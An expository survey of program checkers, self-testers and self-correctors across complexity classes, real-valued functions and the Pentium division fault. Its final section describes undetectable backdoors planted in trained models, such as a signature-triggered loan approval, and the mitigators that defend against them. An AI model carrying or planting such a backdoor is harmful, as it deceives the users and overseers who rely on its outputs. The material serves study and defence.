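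## Which functions can be checked or corrected

Checkers and self-correctors both depend on a relation between the value of f at one input and its values at others. For addition and matrix multiplication, the relation is a simple identity. Complexity theorists have found suitable relations even for problems far too hard for any computer to solve at useful sizes. Yet nobody knows whether satisfiability, which is probably much easier than those problems, has a checker.

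### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources that solving them takes as inputs grow. Four classes are important for checking:

- NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short, easily verified proof. An example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true.
- #P contains the functions that count such proofs, such as the number of choices that make a formula true.
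- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input length.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Satisfiability is complete for NP, and the permanent is complete for #P. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem in any of these four classes, so a checker for one counts as efficient if its running time, excluding P's, is polynomial.

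### Checkers as restricted interactive proofs

The checker for a "no" answer in graph isomorphism uses P as the prover in an interactive proof. Blum and Kannan proved that checkers for yes/no problems always correspond to proofs of this kind. A problem f has a checker exactly when both its "yes" and its "no" answers have interactive proofs with two special features:

1. The honest prover needs only the ability to answer instances of f.
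2. The verifier has to guard only against static provers.

These are called function-restricted interactive proofs. If f has them, the checker runs P on x, then acts as the verifier for that answer and sends its questions to P. If P is correct on every input, it acts as the honest prover and convinces the verifier. If P(x) is wrong, P is a static prover of a false claim, so it almost always fails to convince the verifier. Conversely, a verifier with a checker for f can run it on x, using the prover in place of P. The verifier accepts a claim of "yes" only if the prover answers "yes" on x and the checker outputs "correct".

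The limit on the honest prover means that a problem can have an interactive proof but no checker. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) gives an example from cryptography of how much this limit matters. The problem is to decide whether x, which shares no factor with N, is the remainder of a square modulo N. To confirm a "no", the verifier picks a random r that shares no factor with N, flips a coin to decide whether to send r² or x · r², and asks the prover whether the number sent is a square modulo N. If N = 15, r² always leaves a remainder of 1 or 4. For x = 2, x · r² leaves 2 or 8, so a prover that recognises squares can always tell which number the verifier sent. For x = 4, which is a square, x · r² also leaves 1 or 4, so the prover can only guess.

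A "yes" is harder to confirm because the natural proof is a square root of x, and nobody knows how to find one using a program that only recognises squares. The only proofs Bellare and Goldwasser knew of required a prover able to factor N, except in special cases such as when N has a fixed number of prime factors.

The restriction to static provers has the opposite effect, because a problem may have a checker even if it has no ordinary interactive proof. But there is an upper limit, since *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, places every problem with a checker in both NEXP and coNEXP. Every "yes" or "no" answer to such a problem therefore has a proof of at most exponential length that a computer can verify in exponential time. The proof can list P's answers to every query the checker might make, and the verifier has time to run the checker with every possible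 sequence of coin flips.

### Very hard problems with checkers

The permanent is a polynomial, so it has a self-corrector. A checker also needs a way to test the program P, and expanding the permanent along the matrix's first row provides one. For an n × n matrix, this means multiplying each entry in the first row by the permanent of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then adding the products.

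The tester starts with 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanent is their only entry, and works upwards. At size k it draws random matrices and compares P's answer for each with the value given by the expansion. It gets the smaller permanents by applying the self-corrector to P at size k − 1, which it has already tested. If P passes, its error rate at size k is probably low enough for the corrector to work at that size too. At size 50 the error rate must be below 1/153, which the tester can establish with 99.9% confidence by trying about 1,050 random matrices and finding no mismatch. Once P passes at size n, the tester and the corrector combine into a checker in the usual way.

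By a rough count, the whole procedure takes ten billion queries for n = 50. The number of queries grows only polynomially with n, while the best known algorithms for the permanent take exponential time. Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, trace the method to Noam Nisan's work on proofs with two provers.

They also state a theorem by Richard Beigel that extends such results to other problems. If a program for f can be used to solve g, and a program for g can be used to solve f, then f has a checker exactly when g has one. To check a program P for f on input x, the checker uses P to build a program for g, then uses that program to compute f(x). It tests every answer about g with g's checker. If all of them pass, the result is almost certainly f(x), and the checker compares it with P(x). The permanent is #P-complete and has a checker,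 so every #P-complete function has one.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof whose honest prover needs only polynomial memory. Computing the prover's answers is therefore a PSPACE problem, so a program for a PSPACE-complete problem can supply them. "No" answers have proofs of the same kind, because swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change how much memory a problem needs. Every PSPACE-complete problem therefore has a checker.

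EXP-complete problems also have checkers, but this result relies heavily on the assumption that the program P is static. Ordinary interactive proofs don't go beyond PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller than EXP. But Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that several exponential-time provers that cannot communicate with each other can prove the answer to any EXP problem. A static program can play the role of all these provers, since its answer to one question can't depend on the other questions.

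These theorems have little bearing on real software. A checker for a PSPACE-complete problem runs P on inputs that encode steps of a prover's calculation, which are very different from the inputs that programmers design solvers for. A solver that works well on typical inputs but fails on these would not pass the check.

### Extending a function to a polynomial

PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete problems also have self-correctors, although they are not polynomials to begin with. The correctors use the polynomial g behind Beaver and Feigenbaum's instance-hiding schemes, which agrees with f on all inputs made of zeros and ones. If f takes n bits and returns one bit, this polynomial is

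g(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_y f(y) · c(x₁, y₁) · … · c(x_n, y_n),

where y runs over all strings of n bits, and c(x_i, y_i) is x_i if y_i is 1 and 1 − x_i if y_i is 0. If x consists of zeros and ones, every term is 0 except the one with y = x, so g(x) = f(x). The polynomial g is called the low-degree extension of f. Its degree is at most n, so over a field with at least n + 2 elements, Lipton's corrector can compute g(x) from n + 1 random queries.

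For example, let f be the OR of two bits, which is 1 unless both are 0. Its extension is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. To compute f(1, 0) modulo 5 with the random direction (2, 3), the corrector queries g at (3, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 4). The answers are 2, 1 and 3. The interpolation formula for degree 2 gives 3 · 2 − 3 · 1 + 3 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5, the correct value of f(1, 0).

Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe a later improvement that rewrites f as a polynomial of lower degree in different variables, which reduces the number of queries from n + 1 to about n/log n + 1.

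The corrector needs values of g, but P is a program for f. In the example, P would have to answer at (3, 3), where the OR of two bits is undefined. If f has 50 input bits and the field has 53 elements, a random query consists entirely of zeros and ones with probability less than 10^(−71), so in practice the corrector would never send P an input from the original domain.

This is a serious obstacle for trained models, because training examples of f come only from the original domain and there is no reason to expect a model's output elsewhere to equal g. Training the model on g as well would require labels for g. The extension of OR has a short formula, but when a function is known only through examples, the label at a typical point outside the domain depends on all 2^50 (about 10^15) values of f.

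Feigenbaum and Fortnow avoid the difficulty for PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete problems. Computing g means adding up 2^n terms, which takes a long time but little memory, so if f is in PSPACE, g is too. If f is also complete for PSPACE, the corrector can translate each question about g into questions about f. The same argument works for EXP. The translated questions are not uniformly distributed, but their distribution depends only on the length of x, as the definition of a random self-reduction requires. Correction therefore depends on P's error rate on these questions, rather than on uniformly random inputs.

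Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove a similar result for problems that ask whether the number of solutions is odd. The field of integers modulo 2 has only two elements, which is too few for interpolation, so they use a larger field and write each of its elements as a matrix of zeros and ones.

Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan later constructed a PSPACE-complete problem that is itself randomly self-reducible, without any translation. Like the permanent, it reduces to smaller instances of itself. *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (Arunachalam, Grilo and colleagues, 2021) mentions that earlier proofs used the problem to connect learning algorithms with the limits of small circuits.

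### The open question of satisfiability

Checkers exist for programs that count the solutions of a logical formula and for programs that decide whether the number of solutions is odd. Nobody knows whether a checker exists for programs that decide only whether there is at least one solution. This seems paradoxical, because a program that counts solutions can also tell whether there are any.

A program P for a harder problem is also a more capable prover. The checker can ask P only about the problem P solves, and answers about satisfiability may not contain enough information to prove that they are correct.

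A checker can verify a "yes" on satisfiability by asking the program P further questions. Suppose P reports that a formula with 50 variables is satisfiable. The checker sets the first variable to true and asks P whether the simplified formula is still satisfiable. If P answers "no", the checker sets the variable to false instead. It repeats this for each remaining variable. After 50 queries, it has a value for every variable and can test directly whether these values make the formula true.

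A "no" means that all 2^50 possible choices fail. Interactive proofs exist for this claim, but according to Bellare and Goldwasser, all the known ones need a prover that can do more than decide satisfiability. The best upper bound they cite is a prover that can solve #P problems, such as counting how many choices succeed.

By Beigel's theorem, if satisfiability had a checker, so would every other NP-complete problem, including many in scheduling and circuit design. A user could then check a solver's claim that no solution exists by making a polynomial number of queries to the solver, instead of reading a proof that may be exponentially long. The checker wouldn't provide a fast algorithm for satisfiability, since the program being checked would still have to supply the answers.

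Mahmoody and Xiao report that there is no widely held belief about whether a checker for satisfiability exists. They show that its existence would follow from several results researchers have sought. One concerns Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only her own. Every finite game has one, and a proposed equilibrium is easy to verify, so programs that find equilibria are trivial to check. If such a program could be used to solve satisfiability, Beigel's theorem would give a checker for satisfiability.

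A checker for satisfiability would also follow from a proof, by the usual kind of reduction, that breaking some one-way function is as hard as solving satisfiability. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them. Whether satisfiability has a checker had been an open question for twenty years, so Mahmoody and Xiao take these connections as evidence that the other results will be hard to prove too.

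A broader definition of a checker might also cover NP-complete problems. *Computationally Sound Proofs* considers proof systems in which false claims may have convincing proofs, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. If a special type of these proofs exists, NP-complete problems have checkers in this broader sense.

### Limits on correcting NP-complete problems

The negative evidence is stronger for self-correctors. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a nonadaptive random self-reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A nonadaptive reduction chooses all its queries before it sees any answers. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with NP, and each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" in a problem's statement. A collapse to the third level would mean that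 alternations beyond that level never make problems harder, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The proof shows that such a reduction would make it too easy to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose satisfiability had a reduction with k = 10 queries and a negligible error probability. A verifier could then test the claim that a formula x is unsatisfiable as follows:

1. Generate the queries for 9k³ = 9,000 independent runs of the reduction on x, and send all 90,000 queries to the prover.
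2. Require a satisfying choice of values with every "yes" answer.
3. Accept if every run gives the result "unsatisfiable" and if, for each of the ten queries in a run, the total number of "yes" answers over all runs is less than 600 below the expected number.

The prover can lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes", because it would have no satisfying values to show for a false "yes". If x is satisfiable, the prover must do this at least once in every run, or some run will give the right result. That makes at least 9,000 false answers, so at least 900 of them are for the same one of the ten queries. The verifier accepts at most 600 fewer "yes" answers to a query than expected, so the prover succeeds only if the true number of "yes" answers is at least 300 above its expected value. The probability of this is at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion, for each of the ten queries.

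The verifier has to know the expected numbers in advance. By the definition of a random self-reduction, these numbers depend only on the length of x, so a short list for each length is enough. The collapse then follows from an earlier theorem.

A self-corrector's queries might instead resemble x, for instance, and the expected number of "yes" answers would then vary with x. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) extends the limit to these correctors. The result covers correctors that work for every program whose error rate is below 1/p(n), where p is some polynomial and n is the input length. The error rate can be measured over any distribution that can be sampled efficiently. The corrector must still fix its queries in advance, but they can depend on x in any way. If an NP-complete problem has such a corrector, the hierarchy collapses to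 the third level.

The proof separates queries that the corrector sends unusually often from the rest. When inputs are uniformly random, only a few queries can be this frequent, so a program that answered "no" to all of them would still have a low error rate. The corrector has to work with that program too, so the verifier can fill in "no" for the frequent queries. The verifier hides the other queries among random ones so that the prover can't tell which answers matter.

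The result also covers reductions to other NP problems and to inverting a one-way function. In *On Nonadaptive Security Reductions of Hitting Set Generators*, Hirahara and Watanabe prove a related limit for algorithms that produce substitutes for random bits, again only for nonadaptive reductions.

Some NP problems that cryptographers consider hard do have similar reductions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed this for problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A program that finds short vectors in most random lattices could be used to find approximate solutions for every lattice. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that this doesn't contradict the limits, because the approximate problem has short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers and so is unlikely to be NP-complete.

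### What adaptive queries leave open

An adaptive self-corrector might still exist for satisfiability. Feigenbaum and Fortnow rule out only random self-reductions with a number of rounds proportional to log n, though each round may contain many queries. Their argument fails with more rounds because a false "no" changes the later queries. These may have more "yes" answers than the queries that would have followed a correct answer, which hides the missing "yes".

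In their analysis with one query per round, the number of runs the prover can spoil roughly doubles each round. To compensate, the verifier needs about 170 million runs for 10 rounds and about 10^33 for 50. For a nonadaptive reduction with k queries, the verifier needs 9k³ runs, which is 9,000 for 10 queries and about 1.1 million for 50.

An adaptive corrector for satisfiability would be useful because a self-tester already exists for users who know roughly what fraction of random formulas are satisfiable. This tester, by Mahmoody and Xiao, works for any NP problem and uses the same kind of counting as Feigenbaum and Fortnow's proof. Suppose a user knows that between 40% and 43% of random formulas of a given length are satisfiable, and she wants to detect an error rate of 6%. She asks P to solve many of these random formulas and outputs "fail" if any solution is wrong or if P solves fewer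 than 39% of them.

A program that is always correct finds solutions for at least 40% of the formulas, apart from sampling error. A program with a 6% error rate either gives false solutions at least 1% of the time, which the tester will detect, or misses solutions for at least 5% of all formulas, in which case it solves at most 38%. For formulas 100 bits long, Mahmoody and Xiao's sample size is about 28,000.

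The user has to get the share of satisfiable formulas from another source, because P's answers can't establish it, but she needs only one rough figure for each input length. Combining this tester with an adaptive corrector would give a checker for satisfiability that needs the same figures.

### Problems without a checker

Some problems have no checker. Andrew Yao found the first in 1990, using a property he called coherence. A problem f is coherent if a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from the values of f at inputs other than x.

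Every yes/no problem with a checker is coherent. To find f(x), we run the checker on two imaginary programs that are right on every other input, one answering "yes" on x and the other "no". One program is right everywhere, so the checker accepts it and rejects the other, which is wrong on x. The accepted program's answer on x is f(x), and neither run requires knowing f(x) in advance.

So if the values of f are unrelated, f has no checker. If a separate coin flip decided each value f(x), the other values would contain no information about it. Such a function has no self-corrector either, because a program that is wrong only on x would look the same whichever value f(x) had.

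No program could compute a table of coin flips, but some computable problems have the same property. Bellare and Goldwasser credit Beigel and Feigenbaum, and independently Hugo Krawczyk, with one that needs only about n^(log\* n) memory, where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. Since log\* n is at most 5 for any n up to 2^65,536, this is barely more than polynomial memory. Every PSPACE-complete problem has a checker, yet a problem that needs slightly more memory may have none. Whether a function f has a checker depends on how its values are related, and the difficulty of computing f is a poor guide to that.

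Bellare and Goldwasser also prove that some problem in NP has no checker, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in a much larger version of NP, where verifying a proof may take doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n). Their result doesn't settle whether satisfiability has a checker. Satisfiability is coherent because a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of two other formulas, obtained by fixing its first variable, is satisfiable.

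### Coverage by type of function

In the table below, the only programs a self-tester has to pass are those that are right on every input. By this standard, every function with a checker has a self-tester, which runs the checker on random inputs. "Open" means that nobody has found the tool or shown that it can't exist.

| Functions | Structure used | Checker | Self-tester | Self-corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
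| Linear functions, modular multiplication | f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) | Yes | Yes, given f on the generators | Yes |
| Modular exponentiation | a^b · a^c = a^(b+c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matrix product, inverse, determinant, rank | Identities of linear algebra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-degree polynomials | Values on a line determine one another | Yes, given enough values of f | Yes, given enough values of f | Yes |
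| Graph isomorphism | Random relabelling | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Permanent and other #P-complete functions | Low degree, expansion into smaller cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the number of solutions is odd | Low-degree extension over a larger field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete problems | Low-degree extension within the same class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NP-complete problems | Solutions are easy to verify | Open | Yes, given the share of "yes" inputs; otherwise open | Nonadaptive: no, unless the hierarchy collapses. Adaptive: open |
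| Functions with unrelated values | None | No | Only with labelled samples | No |

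## Approximate answers and real-valued functions

The identities used so far require exact equality, but most numerical programs round their answers. Suppose f(x) = x/3 and P rounds the result to two decimal places. P is as accurate as its output format allows, but P(1) + P(1) is 0.66 while P(2) is 0.67. P therefore fails 2/9 of exact linearity tests. It fails on the same pairs as Coppersmith's counterexample, which also rounds.

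Trained models that output real numbers, such as price estimates, have the same problem. Their answers almost never equal f(x) exactly, so nearly all would count as errors. For these programs, δ has to count only the inputs on which P is off by more than a tolerance η.

Gemmell and colleagues began the study of approximate testing in 1991. They gave self-testers and self-correctors for linear functions, logarithms and floating-point exponentiation, according to *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size* by Kiwi, Magniez and Santha. In 1993 Ar, Blum, Codenotti and Gemmell added approximate checkers for some trigonometric functions and matrix operations.

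### Linearity within a tolerance

The approximate linearity test draws x and y at random and fails if P(x + y) differs from P(x) + P(y) by more than η. In the example, each answer is off by at most 1/300, so the two quantities differ by at most 3/300 = 0.01, and P always passes with η = 0.01. In general, a program always passes if all its answers are within η/3 of a linear function.

Kiwi and colleagues prove a converse for integers. Suppose the test draws x and y from −4n to 4n and fails with probability ρ ≤ 1/384. Then some exactly linear function T is within 34η of P on all but at most a fraction 64ρ of the integers from −n to n. For example, if P fails 0.1% of its tests, at most 6.4% of these integers are exceptions.

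The proof again builds a corrected function g from the votes P(x + y) − P(y), but it uses the median instead of the most common vote because rounding can make good votes differ. In the example, the votes at x = 1 are 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and a less regular program might produce votes that are all different. The median lies within the range of the good votes as long as fewer than half the votes are badly wrong. The proof shows that P(x) is within η of g(x) for most x, and that g satisfies the linearity identity within 16η for every x and y from −n to n. The exact proof ends at this point because g is linear, but here g is only approximately linear, so the proof must also show that a truly linear function is close to it.

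### Hyers–Ulam stability

Stanisław Ulam asked whether a function that approximately satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that it must if the error is bounded by a constant. Such results are called stability theorems. Kiwi and colleagues credit Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Rubinfeld with recognising the importance of these theorems for program testing.

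Suppose g(x + y) is within η of g(x) + g(y) for all whole numbers x and y. Setting y = x shows that g(2x)/2 is within η/2 of g(x). Similarly, g(4x)/4 is within η/4 of g(2x)/2, and so on. The values g(2^m x)/2^m therefore approach a limit T(x), which is within η/2 + η/4 + η/8 + … = η of g(x). T is exactly linear, because g(2^m x + 2^m y) is within η of g(2^m x) + g(2^m y), and dividing by 2^m shrinks this error to zero as m grows.

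In the rounding example, starting from x = 1, the values are 0.33, 0.67/2 = 0.335, 1.33/4 = 0.3325 and 2.67/8 = 0.33375. They approach 1/3, the slope of the function that P rounds.

A real program accepts only a limited range of inputs, so x cannot be doubled forever. Kiwi and colleagues extend g beyond n by adding g(n) for each n subtracted from the input. If n is 100, for instance, the extended value at 250 is g(50) + 2g(100). The limit T is the straight line through the origin and the point (n, g(n)). The extension doubles the error bound, so if g is linear to within 16η, it is within 32η of T. Adding the distance of η between P and g gives 33η, which the theorem rounds up to 34η. Good programs may be off by η/3, so the errors that the test must detect are about 100 times as large as those it must allow.

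As in the exact case, the user also needs a known value to establish which linear function P is near. However, the generator test, which adds 1 to the input, is no longer enough. If η is 0.01, a program that returns 0.338x instead of x/3 always passes that test, yet its output is off by more than 4,600 when x is a million. Adding n instead of 1 and comparing the change in P's output with a known f(n) gives a much more precise estimate of the slope.

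### Errors that grow with the input

A constant tolerance suits programs that keep a fixed number of decimal places. Floating-point programs keep a fixed number of significant digits, so their rounding errors grow with the size of the answer. With seven digits, an answer near 1 may be off by 0.0000005 and an answer near a million by 0.5. A tolerance small enough for answers near 1 would reject a good program when it returns large answers, while one large enough for answers near a million would accept small answers that are badly wrong.

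Kiwi and colleagues therefore let η grow in proportion to |x|^p, where p is less than 1. The factor of 34 becomes 17(1 + 2^p)/(2 − 2^p), which is about 70 for p = 1/2 and 364 for p = 0.9. The theorem is false at p = 1. A counterexample is θx · log₂(x + 1), where θ is a small constant. It satisfies the linearity identity to within 2θ times the larger of x and y, but its slope increases by about θ each time x doubles, so no straight line stays close to it.

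A tolerance that grows with the inputs also makes errors on small inputs harder to find. If either x or y is large, the tolerance is large too, and an error at the smaller number goes unnoticed. A program that errs only on the smallest 1% of inputs may fail the test only when both numbers are in that 1%, which happens in one test in 10,000. Kiwi and colleagues show that this loss of sensitivity is unavoidable without further conditions on the tolerance, so their bound on the share of bad inputs is proportional to the square root of the failure rate rather than to the failure rate itself.

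Magniez solved both problems by changing the test. For positive inputs up to n, the new test multiplies a small x by 2^k, the smallest power of two that brings it to at least n/2. It then compares P(2^k x + y) with 2^k P(x) + P(y), allowing a difference of up to θn. If n = 1,000 and x = 5, the multiplier is 128, so an error of 0.1 in P(5) contributes 12.8 to the mismatch. If P fails this test with probability ρ below 1/96, it is within 32θx of a linear function on all but a fraction 16ρ of inputs.

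Numerical analysts usually want the error to be small relative to f(x), but the tester doesn't have this value. Magniez estimates f(n) by P(n − y) + P(y) for a random y, and sets the tolerance in proportion to this estimate. The tester needs only additions, comparisons and multiplications by powers of two, and a computer performs these multiplications by shifting binary digits.

### Ranges that are not closed under addition

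If r is uniformly distributed modulo n, then so is x + r for every x. This fails for ordinary addition of numbers between −n and n. For example, if x is n, then x + r falls outside the range for every positive r. The real line has no uniform distribution, because infinitely many intervals of length 1 cannot have equal probabilities that add up to 1.

The early papers dealt with bounded ranges by testing P on a larger range than the conclusion covers. In the theorem by Kiwi and colleagues, the test draws numbers up to 4n and queries P at sums up to 8n, but the conclusion applies only up to n. A user who needs reliable answers up to 1,000 therefore needs a program that works up to 8,000. The wider range also weakens the bound, because the numbers from −n to n make up only about a quarter of those from −4n to 4n. A 1% error rate over the wider range could be a 4% error rate from −n to n.

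Testing polynomials is much more demanding. To test for degree 9, Kiwi and colleagues need a program that works on a range 2,662 times as wide as the one their conclusion covers. Within that narrower range, the conclusion applies only to multiples of 2,520, the smallest positive number divisible by every integer from 1 to 10.

Magniez's tester for relative error avoids the larger range by itself calculating the values beyond n, using the same kind of extension as the stability proof. If n is 1,000 and G is the estimate of f(1,000), the tester uses P(300) + 2G as the value at 2,300.

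### Testers for functions of real numbers

A user's actual inputs are rarely uniform over a range, and the user may not know their distribution. A distribution-free tester measures P's error rate over whatever distribution the inputs come from, as long as it can sample from that distribution. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) gives such a tester for functions of n real variables.

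To correct P at a point p, they draw a random point x from the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on the origin. The usual queries would be x and p − x, but p − x is centred on p, so an attacker could predict roughly where it falls. The corrector avoids this by dividing p by a whole number k large enough to bring p/k within 1/50 of the origin. It then computes

k · [P(p/k − x) + P(x)],

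which equals f(p) if f is linear and both answers are right. A shift of 1/50 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.01, so p/k − x is only slightly more likely than x to hit a wrong answer.

The tester first checks the linearity identity on Gaussian points, then draws inputs from the user's distribution and compares P with the corrected values. To detect a program at distance ε from every linear function, it needs a number of queries proportional to (1/ε) log(1/ε), regardless of n, whereas a tester that cannot choose its queries needs a number of samples proportional to n. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) removed the logarithmic factor from the query count, which gives the best possible growth. Fleming and Yoshida had repeated each correction to make sure all were right. Arora, Kelman and Meir noticed that a single correct comparison is enough to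 expose a bad program, and that a linear program passes every comparison.

These testers assume that P's correct answers are exact. For a point at distance 3 from the origin, k is 150, so an error of η in each of the two answers could become 300η. Fleming and Yoshida also assume that P is continuous, because some nonlinear functions satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) everywhere.

Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, extend the method to polynomials of degree d. They correct P near the origin, using d + 1 points along a random direction as Lipton's corrector does, and extrapolate to more distant points. Their exact tester assumes only that P is bounded in some ball around the origin. The number of queries it makes grows polynomially with d and 1/ε and doesn't depend on n.

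They also give an approximate version with two tolerances, η₁ and η₂. It accepts P if some polynomial of degree d is within η₁ of P at every point. It rejects P if every polynomial of degree d differs from P by more than η₂ on more than a fraction ε of the user's inputs. The guarantee requires nearly all inputs to lie within a known distance R of the origin, and η₂ must be at least 2^((2n)^O(d)) · R^d times η₁. For fixed R, this factor is usually written as 2^(n^O(d)).

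Part of this growth comes from extrapolation. A polynomial of degree 2 that stays within η of zero between −1 and 1 can reach 199η at 10. Most of it comes from combining polynomials on separate lines into one polynomial in n variables, since the error grows with each variable added. With 10 variables and degree 2, the factor would be about 10^120 even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1. P would then need about 120 more correct digits than the user wants, but double-precision numbers have only about 16 in total. The approximate guarantee is therefore unusable with ordinary arithmetic even for 10 variables, and a model can have thousands of inputs.

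The accept condition is also very strong, because it requires P to be close to a polynomial at every point. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a user cannot efficiently test this, and that making this assumption rules out backdoors from the start. Their own method, which draws correlated points from a known distribution, needs P to be accurate only on average. Arora and his co-authors expect their exact tester, with suitable parameters, to also accept programs with a few wrong answers, because its queries would probably miss those answers.

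### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported one of the worst cases. When he divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the processor returned 1.333739 instead of 1.333820. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that a basic arithmetic operation is supposed to be accurate to the last binary digit.

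The processor used a form of long division that looks up each digit of the quotient in a table. *UNDOCUMENTED CORNER*, a magazine column from the time, describes how several entries contained 0 instead of +2. Coe worked out the division method from the pattern of failing inputs and built a model that predicted other failures, which he confirmed on a real chip. The failing divisors have a run of 1s near the start of their binary form. For example, 3,145,727 in binary is 10 followed by twenty 1s.

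Random testing would probably have missed the fault. Coe quotes another user, Andreas Kaiser, who reported only a few wrong results from about 25 billion random arguments. If one division in a billion is wrong, a tester needs about three billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. But Edelman warns against concluding that the division method is too complicated to test, because engineers who know the algorithm can test the table directly.

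Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors permanently into processors. They specified versions for multiplication and division that would catch and repair errors from any cause during the chip's life.

The simplest checker for division multiplies the quotient by the divisor, as Coe did, and compares the product with the original number. The comparison needs a tolerance, which is easy to choose in this case because rounding in double precision would put the product off by about a billionth, while the Pentium's was off by 256. The checker relies on multiplication, which the faulty table didn't affect and which the user can test and correct separately.

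If the check fails, a corrector can multiply both x and y by a random r and divide again, since x/y equals rx/ry. Small whole numbers are a poor choice for r, because multiplying 3,145,727 by 3, 5 or 7 leaves a long run of binary 1s near the start. A random r with many digits usually breaks up the run.

This is enough to correct an accidental fault, but an attacker could make P wrong on every pair whose quotient is x/y, much like the attack on the diagonal of the addition table. A safer corrector uses P only to compute the reciprocal of ry, then multiplies the result by rx. If r is 2^u, with u uniform between 0 and 1, the digits of ry have the same distribution for every y, apart from rounding. An attacker who cannot see r therefore cannot target a particular division. The corrector can try new values of r until a quotient passes the check, so it doesn't need a majority vote. Each multiplication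 adds a small rounding error, so the corrector needs a few extra binary digits to make the final quotient as accurate as a correct division.

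## Repairing a model that may contain a backdoor

The Pentium fault was an accident, but the supplier of a trained model may plant an error on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. But if the true labels have enough structure, a user can correct the model's answers so that a backdoor has no effect, without learning whether there was one.

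### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the 2022 paper's main example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because ordinary applications hardly ever contain the right combination of details.

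One way to build such a backdoor, which works for any model, uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a user with black-box access would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing other people's altered applications would not help her create a new one.

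A user who can read the model's code might notice that it verifies signatures, but the same paper describes another backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that passes each input through a layer of random cosine functions and then fits a linear model to the results. The attacker follows the method on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers. An efficient test that detected the tampering could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version that the paper's statistical tests did not detect, though it doesn't claim that detection is cryptographically hard at that size.

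In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't involve detection. A supplier could prove that it ran the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers it used. Such a proof helps only if the user needs the supplier's computers and not its expertise. The user could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. The user could also add random noise to each input, which works only if the user knows how large the attacker's changes can be.

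### What a secure repair has to guarantee

In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a different defence, based on random self-reduction. They define a backdoor very broadly, as any model with an error rate of at most δ that an attacker has picked to suit himself. Many different models meet that bound for any task, and an honest supplier delivers whichever one its training happens to produce. The definition covers the bank's model, and also a fraud detector that always clears the tax returns of people on a secret list. A defence that works for every model P with an error rate of at most δ therefore works against all these backdoors, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

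The defence is a mitigator, a procedure that queries P and returns labels the attacker could not choose. For each distribution of labelled examples, there must be a "canonical" model that depends on the distribution but not on P. A mitigator is secure if its output is almost the same as the canonical model's for every P with an error rate of at most δ. The canonical model may be random, such as the model the user would get if she did the training herself. It must be accurate on average but may be wrong on some inputs, which the attacker cannot choose.

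For yes/no labels, "almost the same" can mean that replacing the canonical model with the mitigator's output changes the probability of any event by a negligible amount. For numerical labels, Goldwasser and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires the output for each input to be within a tolerance η of the canonical value, except with negligible probability.

A global mitigator returns a whole new model, while a local one takes a single input x and returns only its label. Both must use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the user could discard P and train a replacement. A checker must be faster than computing f for the same reason.

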